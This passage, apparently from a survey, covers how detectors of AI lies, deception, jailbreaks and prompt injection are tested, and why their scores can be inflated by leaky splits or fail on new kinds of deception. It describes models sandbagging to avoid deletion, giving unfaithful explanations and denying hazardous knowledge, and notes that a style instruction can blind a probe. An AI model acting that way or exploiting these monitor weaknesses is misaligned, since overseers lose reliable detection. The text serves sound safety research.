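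Readers of a paper may be unable to notice the problem, because both splits produce training and test sets of almost the same size. Splitting by answer also makes results look more reliable. Over five random splits, the standard deviation for LOTUS on NQ-Open was 1.0 points when splitting by answer and 5.2 when splitting by question. HARP's released code splits by answer, and HARP's published AUROC for Qwen on NQ-Open is 0.84. When Sharma and colleagues ran that code on their own data, they got 0.81, which fell to 0.68 when they split by question.

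A grouped split doesn't remove every advantage of this kind. A detector may learn what hard questions look like in general and give high scores to all answers to a new hard question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC using only pairs of answers to the same question. The lookup detector in the example would score 0.5 on this measure. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.678 and LOTUS's from 0.878 to 0.821, while on TyDiQA-GP neither fell.

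Both measures have their uses. Knowing that a question is hard can help an operator who sends doubtful answers to a reviewer, but it does not help one who wants to pick the true answer out of ten answers to that question.

### Runs of the same task

The same problem arises with agents, because benchmarks often contain many runs of one task. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested a detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, that classifies finished agent sessions as benign or attacked. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions built from 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database.

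One version of the detector read only metadata, namely the name of each tool, the length of its response, and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text, and identical texts always give the same number, but similar texts usually give unrelated ones. Another version read the content of the arguments and responses as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Zavrak compared a random split with one that kept each task entirely on one side of the split, and averaged the results over three training runs.

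| What the detector read | Random split | Split by task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

Zavrak attributes the gap to memorised tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the list of tools reveals which task the agent was doing. The hash could make this worse, because it is informative mainly about arguments the detector saw in training.

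The choice of split also affects what a developer would build. Metadata is about nine points behind content under a random split, but 25 points behind when the test tasks are new. An operator who would rather not store users' data might see only the random-split result and decide that metadata is good enough.

Even 0.891 may be too high. The benign sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted one model. A detector could score better by recognising how that model writes its tool calls, and splitting the data by task would not prevent this.

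Grouping made little difference in one other case, AgentDrift, which is one of the benchmarks that Abbasi and colleagues used. Each agent run in AgentDrift contains an invented user profile with a name, company and contacts. In the original random split, 99.3% of test runs share their profile with a training run. The researchers made five new splits in which training and test runs shared no profiles, and found no statistically distinguishable fall in AUROC for any of 25 combinations of detector and split.

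Holding out whole tasks made little difference either. AUROC rose by 2.3 points for the regression on tool-call counts and the summary features, and fell by 2.0 points for the neural network. The 95% intervals for both changes include zero, though the network's extends to a loss of 5.4 points. A regression on tool counts alone, the closest match to Zavrak's metadata detector, scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on new tasks.

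Abbasi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the benchmark assigns tools. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain, such as banking or e-mail, share one set of tools, so the tools don't reveal the task. The profiles appear to carry almost no information about the label. When the researchers masked the profile details, the AUROC of a detector that reads the full text changed by at most 0.001.

Overlap between training and test data inflates a detector's score only when the detector can identify a case's family from its input and the family helps predict the label. The family may help because attacks are more common in some tasks, or because the detector has memorised what a normal run of that task looks like.

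How much this matters depends on what will be new once the detector is in use. If a company's agent repeats the same 80 tasks every day, the detector benefits from memorising them, and a random split gives a reasonable estimate of its performance. If users bring their own tasks, the tester should split by task. If it is unclear which grouping matters, the tester can train and test the detector with several groupings and compare the results, which requires no new data or labels.

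### Choosing a design after seeing the results

Before training a probe, a developer must choose which layers to read, how to combine the activations of many tokens into one list (pooling), and what type of classifier to use. If the developer tries several designs on the test set and reports the best score, that score is too high even when the split is clean.

When a developer picks the detector that scores best on a test set, luck alone can raise its score by several points. Suppose the test set contains 200 safe and 200 unsafe cases, and the developer tries 20 detectors that all have a true AUROC of 0.90. By a standard approximation, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score 0.93 on average. Because the detectors share the same test cases, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the gain smaller,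 but it still grows with the number of detectors tried.

Sharma and colleagues used the same LOTUS design for all models and datasets, but they also reported alternatives, which show how much room there was for selection. LOTUS uses nine consecutive layers from the middle of the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, other sets of nine layers scored 2.2 points higher on TruthfulQA and 3.2 points higher on TyDiQA-GP. Pooling mattered less, since the full version was always within 0.74 points of the best alternative. The classifier mattered most. With Qwen on NQ-Open, a random forest scored 0.793 and a logistic regression 0.692, though the logistic regression was slightly better on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA with Llama, LOTUS and ACT-ViT were only 0.12 points apart, so choosing the layers after seeing the test scores could easily have decided which method scored higher.

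Developers can also overstate a detector's accuracy by setting the threshold after they see the labels. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, teams had to submit a yes-or-no decision on each transcript as well as a score. On one of the two validation datasets, a simple language-model judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.961 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.89 at the best threshold. A developer who set the threshold this way could report roughly 0.89, which an operator using the judge's own decisions would not get.

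The remedy is to divide the data into three parts, one for training, one for making choices (validation) and one for a single final test. *AegisMCP* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for agents on home routers and similar devices, splits its data by session, tunes thresholds on the validation part and reports results on the test part. Each session or task has to stay within one of the three parts. Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test, so the choice of when to stop training also depended on tasks the detector had not been trained on.

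A public leaderboard can turn a test set into a validation set. The research group EleutherAI led Aletheia's Quest for most of the month. Its two researchers used coding agents to build around 290 detector variants, and the rules let teams submit a new detector every 30 minutes. By the end of the second week, the group had made 26 submissions and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Some of that progress was surely real, but repeated feedback from the same two datasets lets a team tune its detector to the quirks of those datasets.

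The organisers planned for this by making the final ranking depend on the average AUROC over held-out test datasets, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). EleutherAI published its account before those results were out, so that account doesn't show how far the leaderboard scores would fall. EleutherAI had already stopped trusting small differences in those scores, having found that two detectors a few thousandths apart could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It assembled 28 other test sets, with 6,168 examples in total, to choose between detectors.

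### Variation between seeds and folds

Training usually involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different detector. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their neural network to agent runs from a new domain, the threshold from training failed with every seed, raising too many alarms with some seeds and too few with others. A tester who had trained the network only once would have reported either too many alarms or too few as a property of the method.

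A detector's score also varies with the choice of test cases. On NQ-Open with Qwen, LOTUS averaged an AUROC of 0.793 and ACT-ViT 0.791 over five splits, both with standard deviations of more than five points. Sharma and colleagues attribute the variation in LOTUS's score to the small number of correct answers in the test set, about 280. On TriviaQA, which has almost three times as many questions, both detectors had standard deviations of at most 0.3 points.

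Related rows also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a test set has ten answers to each of 100 questions, and the outcomes for answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers then estimate an average only as precisely as about 182 independent answers would (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Testers can account for this by calculating error bars from random resamples of whole questions or tasks instead of single rows. Abbasi and colleagues did this for one of their benchmarks, which has 117 groups of runs. Where they had trained a detector with several seeds, they also chose a seed at random for each resample, so the error bars include variation from both the sampling of groups and the training seed.

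*Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors of facial movements in video, shows how misleading a single split can be when the behaviour is rare. The researchers used cross-validation, dividing the data into three equal parts, called folds, and testing on each in turn after training on the other two. Each person appeared in only one fold. They repeated this with four random assignments of people to folds and changed nothing else.

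Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over twelve movements, the 95% margin was ±0.065 for F1 and about half that for AUROC. For one of the rarest movements, present in roughly 3% to 6% of cases, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 across folds. For common movements, it varied by only a few hundredths.

Hinduja and colleagues conclude that many published improvements on this dataset could be noise, since the best and worst methods they list differ by 0.041. That conclusion is probably too strong, because their margin describes a single movement in a single fold, while published scores average over several movements and folds. Their result for rare movements is more relevant to detectors of unsafe behaviour. A test set with only a few dozen attacks can give very different precision and recall depending on which attacks it contains, even when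 the AUROC barely changes.

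## Lie and deception detectors tested on other kinds of deception

Held-out examples from the same dataset usually contain the same kind of lie as the training data, but a model in use may deceive people in ways the dataset doesn't cover. To find out whether a detector can catch these too, testers train it on one kind of deception and test it on another. For example, they train it on false statements about geography and test it on a model that hides what it can do.

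### Apollo Research's probes

An encouraging early result came from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using two simple datasets. In one, a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, and the researchers then fed in the same true statement as the model's answer. They cut off the last few words of each statement so that it could still have ended truthfully or falsely. Because the answer was worded the same in both conditions, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. The other dataset contained responses to simple roleplaying scenarios.

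The probes were then tested on more realistic deception by the same model. It played a dishonest car salesman, concealed that it had traded on an insider tip, and deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

The 1% false alarm rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest trader answering a question about insider tips. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception when there is no intent to deceive. They call probes promising but don't think they perform well enough yet to be a robust defence.

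Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator using the probe would therefore miss about 27 in every 100 deceptive answers, whereas the original figures implied at most five. The correction did not change the AUROC.

### Liars' Bench

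Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released the benchmark Liars' Bench in November 2025 to cover a wider range of lies, all written by the tested models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about, such as the world, the model itself or something in the prompt. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, Apollo's kind of probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of these settings.

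*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language-model judge did best overall but could not detect lies in which a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous. A judge cannot tell whether "I don't know how to do that" is true unless it knows what the model knows.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* gives more detail on four of the benchmark's datasets. The researchers trained probes on separate examples of honest and deceptive answers and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probes read activations from an early layer and from one about two-thirds of the way through the model. For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROC for the ordinary linear probe and this comparison probe.

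| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

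The linear probe averaged 0.47 over the eight tests, and five other designs averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. The comparison probe averaged 0.93, so the activations contained something that separated lies from honest answers in each dataset. Its score isn't a strict upper limit for the other probes, because it used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. It could also have used incidental features of each dataset.

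An AUROC of 0.13 means that the honest answer scored higher than the lie in about 87% of pairs, plausibly because the honest answer here admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie is a denial that looks like an ordinary harmless reply. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87 on this dataset but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the first. An operator would therefore have to know which kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse them.

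Changing the layer doesn't solve the problem either, because reading the later layer helped with the gender secret but hurt on the multiple-choice questions. With the default threshold, the later-layer probe detected 99% of lies in the first dataset and none in the last. Some labels are doubtful, especially for the multiple-choice questions, but random labelling mistakes would pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.13.

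### Fine-tuned detectors and unfamiliar lies

One possible explanation for such failures is that many detectors learn from lies that the model did not write itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, tested this by collecting models' own lies. They devised 12 settings and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The main kinds of lie were:

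- Factual lies. A model contradicts something it stated correctly in a neutral conversation, for example while acting as a family's spokesperson.
- Sandbagging. A chess model learns from its system prompt that a rating above a set limit will lead to its deletion, and it picks the worse of two moves. Other models deny abilities that they show elsewhere.
- Unfaithful explanations. Examples in the prompt teach the model that the option marked with a star is correct. It then picks a wrong option with a star and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.
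- Roleplay. A company's media specialist blames a product recall on packaging when the real concern was contamination.
- Sycophancy. The model gives up a belief it has stated in order to agree with the user.

Hopkins and colleagues first picked out possible lies in the usual way, by comparing neutral and pressured answers. GPT-5 then reviewed them with access to the correct answers and other background information. The review changed about 25% of labels, and 46% for a variant called self-sycophancy, where the model judges a text differently if it is presented as its own. One of the researchers labelled a small sample by hand, with ten examples for most kinds of lie. GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten cases of sycophancy but on only seven of the ten unfaithful explanations. Some of the labels in this dataset are therefore uncertain, and the researchers say they find it hard to trust even their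 best ones.

Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors that read a transcript and answer whether they had lied in it. Each detector was trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half, with about 5,000 examples per group and equal numbers of lies and truths. On the kinds used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap.

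How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the transcripts looked. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on models that deny being able to draw pictures with text characters also caught chess sandbagging, where the model likewise claims to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and detectors trained on factual lies failed on roleplay.

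### Asking a larger model

Hopkins and colleagues got much better results by prompting a larger model without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its own lies. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. Larger models did better overall, though not at every step up in size.

Models detected lies better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". Some of this difference may come from the response format, because the simplest self-report prompt asked for a single letter, while the third-person prompts let the model explain its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100.

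The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well the judges detect deception. GPT-5 settled the labels by reading the same transcripts with extra information, so another capable language model may agree with it partly because the two make similar mistakes. The settings also included debates in which the system prompt openly tells the model to lie, which a judge that sees the prompt can easily detect. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a small model should compare it with a larger one without special training. On the Liars' Bench examples where a model denies knowledge, a larger judge would probably still fail, since the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

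### Why the fine-tuned detectors failed

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it follows the star but explains its choice from the content of the question, the process that writes the explanation may lack the information that the star mattered. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and training it to report the influence would require information it doesn't have. The advantage of third-person prompts fits this account, but the researchers did not examine the model's internals, and the difference in format could also explain that advantage.

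Some of the labelled lies may also be reflexes, a problem that Smith and colleagues raised. A detector trained on reflexive sycophancy would learn to recognise agreement. A large share of the self-sycophancy labels changed on review, which supports this explanation for that setting.

Smith and colleagues also raise a third possibility, that the context may change what the model believes. A detector trained on the resulting contradictions would learn to detect a change of role, which could explain why training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

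If the labels are partly wrong, the scores of 0.70 to 0.75 might understate how well a detector recognises real lies. The result can't be all noise, though, because the detectors reached 0.95 on the kinds of deception they were trained on. They had learned something consistent about each kind of transcript, but it helped little on other kinds.

### Changes of style

A detector can also fail when the kind of lie stays the same but the model writes in a different style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to four sizes of Gemma 3 under honest and deceptive system prompts and trained a linear probe on the activations. Kumar then tested the probe on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, formal academic prose and sarcasm.

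| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, original style | Average AUROC, eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar suggests that the probe did worst on the largest model because that model follows style instructions most faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probe relied on. Someone could accidentally disable such a detector by adding "respond like a pirate" to a system prompt.

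Training on more styles seemed to fix the collapse. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where its average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

But the new 27B probe also read a different layer, which contributed to its result. On the four unseen styles, the original probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485. A probe trained on the same plain data at layer 34 averaged 0.921, and adding the styled examples raised this to 0.983. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. Kumar chose layer 34 during the training on varied styles, so the extra data may have helped to find it, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

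It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception at all. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. In Kumar's tests on the 4B and 27B models, the probe distinguished both these failed lies and successful lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probe had probably learned to recognise that the model had been instructed to deceive. This could help an operator worried about malicious system prompts, but not one worried about a model that lies without being told to.

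Kumar also tested each probe on other kinds of deception, using a roleplay dataset and one based on MASK. For the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on roleplay and 0.147 on MASK. The roleplay probe scored 0.774 on factual questions and 0.222 on MASK, and the MASK probe scored 0.402 and 0.502 on the other two. Kumar found no average improvement from moving the probes to the layers that best suited the test data. That follow-up is hard to interpret because its starting average for the 27B model is 0.60, while the six figures above average 0.42.

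### Deception compared with other behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, examined whether poor transfer is specific to deception. They trained five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes inputs (conversations in which the model's response could have serious consequences). The table shows the AUROC of the best probe for each test.

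| Behaviour | Same source | New data | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Identical answers, with only the system prompt making them honest or deceptive | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplay with a true or false answer | 0.706 |
| High-stakes inputs | 0.996 | Real conversations instead of short synthetic messages | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | A professor's claims about arithmetic instead of cities, translations or companies | 0.879 |

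The drop in performance depended more on the format of the new data than on the behaviour being detected. The deception probes were trained on pairs that differ only in the system prompt. They did very well on new data with that structure and much worse on roleplay, where the answer itself differs. Every high-stakes probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations.

A design that worked well for one behaviour could also work poorly for another. Probes that read only the last token were the worst at recognising high-stakes conversations but among the best at recognising sycophancy. In the sycophancy dataset, the word that echoes or corrects the user usually comes at the end of the reply. High-stakes conversations have no such word, and the evidence can be anywhere in the text.

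These results are much lower than the 0.964 that Apollo's probe for the 70-billion-parameter model had scored on the same roleplay dataset. Bajwa and Poesio think the smaller model is the most likely reason. Results from Cooney and colleagues give this some support. They tested 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters, and all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, at least for prompted lies. But Bajwa and Poesio also cite an earlier measurement in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. A difference of 0.03 would explain little of the gap of about 0.2 between their own high-stakes result and the published one.

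Detectors of human lies in written text seem to lose less accuracy on new datasets. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 years of research, estimated an accuracy of 81.1% when researchers tested detectors on parts of the same dataset and 76.4% when they used a different one. However, the new datasets may often have contained similar kinds of lies, because 64% of the reports studied outright fabrication and 42% used fake reviews. Only 24% of the models in the review had been tested on independent data.

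### Separate probes for separate threats

Researchers have proposed three ways to improve transfer. The strongest evidence is for training on the particular kind of deception an operator expects, using examples in varied styles. There is much less evidence that any method will catch a kind of deception that nobody anticipated.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes matched to stated threats. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B using Apollo's method, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They therefore wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

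The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and a single probe chosen on separate validation data reached 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers chose these probes after seeing the test scores, so luck inflates the figure. To check whether the choice was stable, they split each dataset in half. The same probe scored best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

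An operator has to choose a probe before seeing any results. To test how well this can be done, Natarajan and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe matching the kind of deception beat the default probe on 12 datasets but ranked among the top three on only eight. Knowing the threat therefore helps, but a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate what it will detect.

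Some of the improvement comes from avoiding false alarms on honest answers. In one scenario, the model acts as a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth went against what the role required. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies scored the same answer as honest.

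Even the best targeted probes were weak on some datasets, with an AUROC of 0.697 on factual lies from MASK and 0.657 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This result and the 0.95 that Hopkins and colleagues found on familiar lies suggest that an operator should collect real examples of the threat as well as write an instruction that describes it.

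Using several probes at once increases the chance of a false alarm, which these averages don't reflect. If an operator runs 16 probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, 14.9% of safe cases (1 − 0.99^16) will raise at least one alarm. Related probes tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower this figure. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining probes but leave testing the combinations to future work.

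### Broader training data

The main evidence for broader training data is Kumar's experiment, which tested new styles of one kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lie in training, but detection of unfamiliar kinds did not improve. When Cooney and colleagues replaced Apollo's training data with the more varied sets from Natarajan's group, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

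These results are compatible, because examples in several styles can stop a probe from relying on one way of writing but don't train it to detect what a factual lie has in common with sandbagging. Training data can also be too narrow in format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight published probes, notes that one was trained on bare factual statements and can struggle with chat. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different models that have learned to lie, which would test varied training data more broadly than any of these experiments.

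### Selecting components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restrict which parts of the activations a probe can use, without changing the training data. They start by calculating principal components, the directions along which the activations of the training examples vary most. A probe trained on only some of these components can't learn shortcuts from the rest.

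One study trained probes on roleplay with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging. To see how well such probes could do, it ran a search that added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled test-domain examples. The probe still learned only from roleplay. On the two harder datasets, it performed nearly as well as a probe trained directly on the test domain, using 8 to 15 components on average. The roleplay data therefore contained a usable signal, but the ordinary probe had put its weight on the wrong components.

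An operator facing a new kind of deception has no labelled examples of it to guide such a search. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other situations. No component was rated above 6, and they kept the 19 that were rated 6 in both of two runs.

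| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The gain in the first row is the best evidence so far that a probe can improve on an unfamiliar kind of deception without any examples of it. That gain comes from one model and one training dataset, and the sandbagging score is still too low for a detector that has to block actions or stop a run.

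## Attack and agent detectors tested on other datasets, tools and benchmarks

Detectors of jailbreaks and of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) are easier to test on unfamiliar data than lie detectors are, because researchers have published many datasets of attacks and the labels rarely depend on what a model believed. A tester can therefore train a detector on most of these datasets and test it on the rest. Detectors of hijacked agents also need to be tested with tools that never appeared in the training data, because an agent in use may have such tools.

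### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections in e-mails, tables, code and tool outputs. The benign ones include office e-mails from the company Enron and ordinary questions and instructions. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the user's message and tested them with a leave-one-dataset-out test, which works as follows:

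1. Set one dataset aside, for example the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.
2. Train a probe on all the other datasets.
3. Use this probe to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set the next one aside and train a new probe.
5. After the last round, calculate the accuracy for each dataset and one AUROC for all the scores together.

Two of the datasets use the same password prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds. For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation on shuffled prompts, so the training data included many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt.

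| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, a benign prompt outranks a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the dataset is new. The increase may partly come from pooling scores from 17 different probes. If one probe gives generally lower scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. Such shifts would still be a problem for an operator, who has to fix the threshold before the new data arrive.

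The results also varied between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. It raised false alarms on 17.4% of the Enron e-mails and on 0.4% of the instructions in another benign dataset. Results for one model did not predict results for another. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, while two probes on different layers of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% and 64.8%.

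### Features that identify the dataset

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe that recognises which of these datasets a prompt came from can therefore get the label right without detecting an attack. For example, if the only e-mails in the training data are benign, the probe can learn that anything formatted as an e-mail is safe. This rule will also work on held-out e-mails from the same dataset, but it fails on a new dataset of attacks that arrive by e-mail.

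The activations contain plenty of information for such rules. Fomin trained a classifier on them to name the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Accuracy was 96.6% on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each stands for one concept.

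To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, w₍₋ᵢ₎. The retention of a feature is its worst case over all datasets:

retention = minimum over i of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w

For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.3 when one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.15. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

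This makes dataset identity a plausible explanation for the gap, but the experiments don't prove it. Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing random directions in the activations had almost no effect, but removing the 16 that best identify the dataset lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of e-mail attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that some of these directions also help to identify attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

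On five datasets that contain reasonable numbers of both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was new to the detector, so one-class datasets do not explain the whole drop.

### Holding out whole families of datasets

Leaving out one dataset is too easy a test if a closely related dataset stays in the training data. The clearest measurement of this comes from deepfake detection, where Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, compared ways of combining four video detectors on 22 datasets. They grouped the datasets into 12 families whose members share people or genuine footage. They discovered only in a later audit that one dataset contained 48 of the 178 genuine videos in another.

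The table compares two elaborate ways of combining the detectors with simpler averages of their scores. It shows the gain in AUROC, in points.

| What the test holds out | Weighting the detectors separately for each video | Training a new classifier on all their features |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | +0.36 | +3.71 |
| One dataset | +0.16 | +1.19 |
| One family | −0.07 | +0.28 |

Neither gain in the last row is distinguishable from zero. A researcher who left out only one dataset would have reported that the new classifier was better by more than a point. The size of this effect may not carry over to language models, but some prompt datasets are also related to each other. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one benign dataset is left out, some of its prompts may therefore still be in the training data as part of another dataset.

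Fomin also left whole categories of data out of training. Accuracy on the two datasets of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when both were excluded. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy changed by at most one point. The large drop can't be attributed to leakage alone, because excluding both datasets also left the probe with far fewer direct harmful requests to learn from.

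Benign data should also be held out by source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a test of AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, and AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average with no false alarms. But the benign test prompts came from the same sources as the benign training prompts. The high recall is encouraging for new attacks of this type, but the false-positive rate is weak evidence of how AdvGuard would perform on prompts from new users. The attacks may also have been easy to detect partly because AdvGuard had been trained on benign prompts similar to those in the test.

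### Asking the model to classify its input

Fomin offered no way to close the gap, but *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later found a way to improve probes on new datasets. After the user's message, the method adds a 29-token instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system discards the instruction before the model answers, so the user receives the usual response.

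The researchers used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and left out one at a time. They compared the malicious prompts in each dataset with the same pool of benign prompts, so that differences between datasets would reflect the attacks. They also tried texts of similar length that served only part of the instruction's purpose, to find out which part mattered. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding no text.

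| Text added after the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| A request to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
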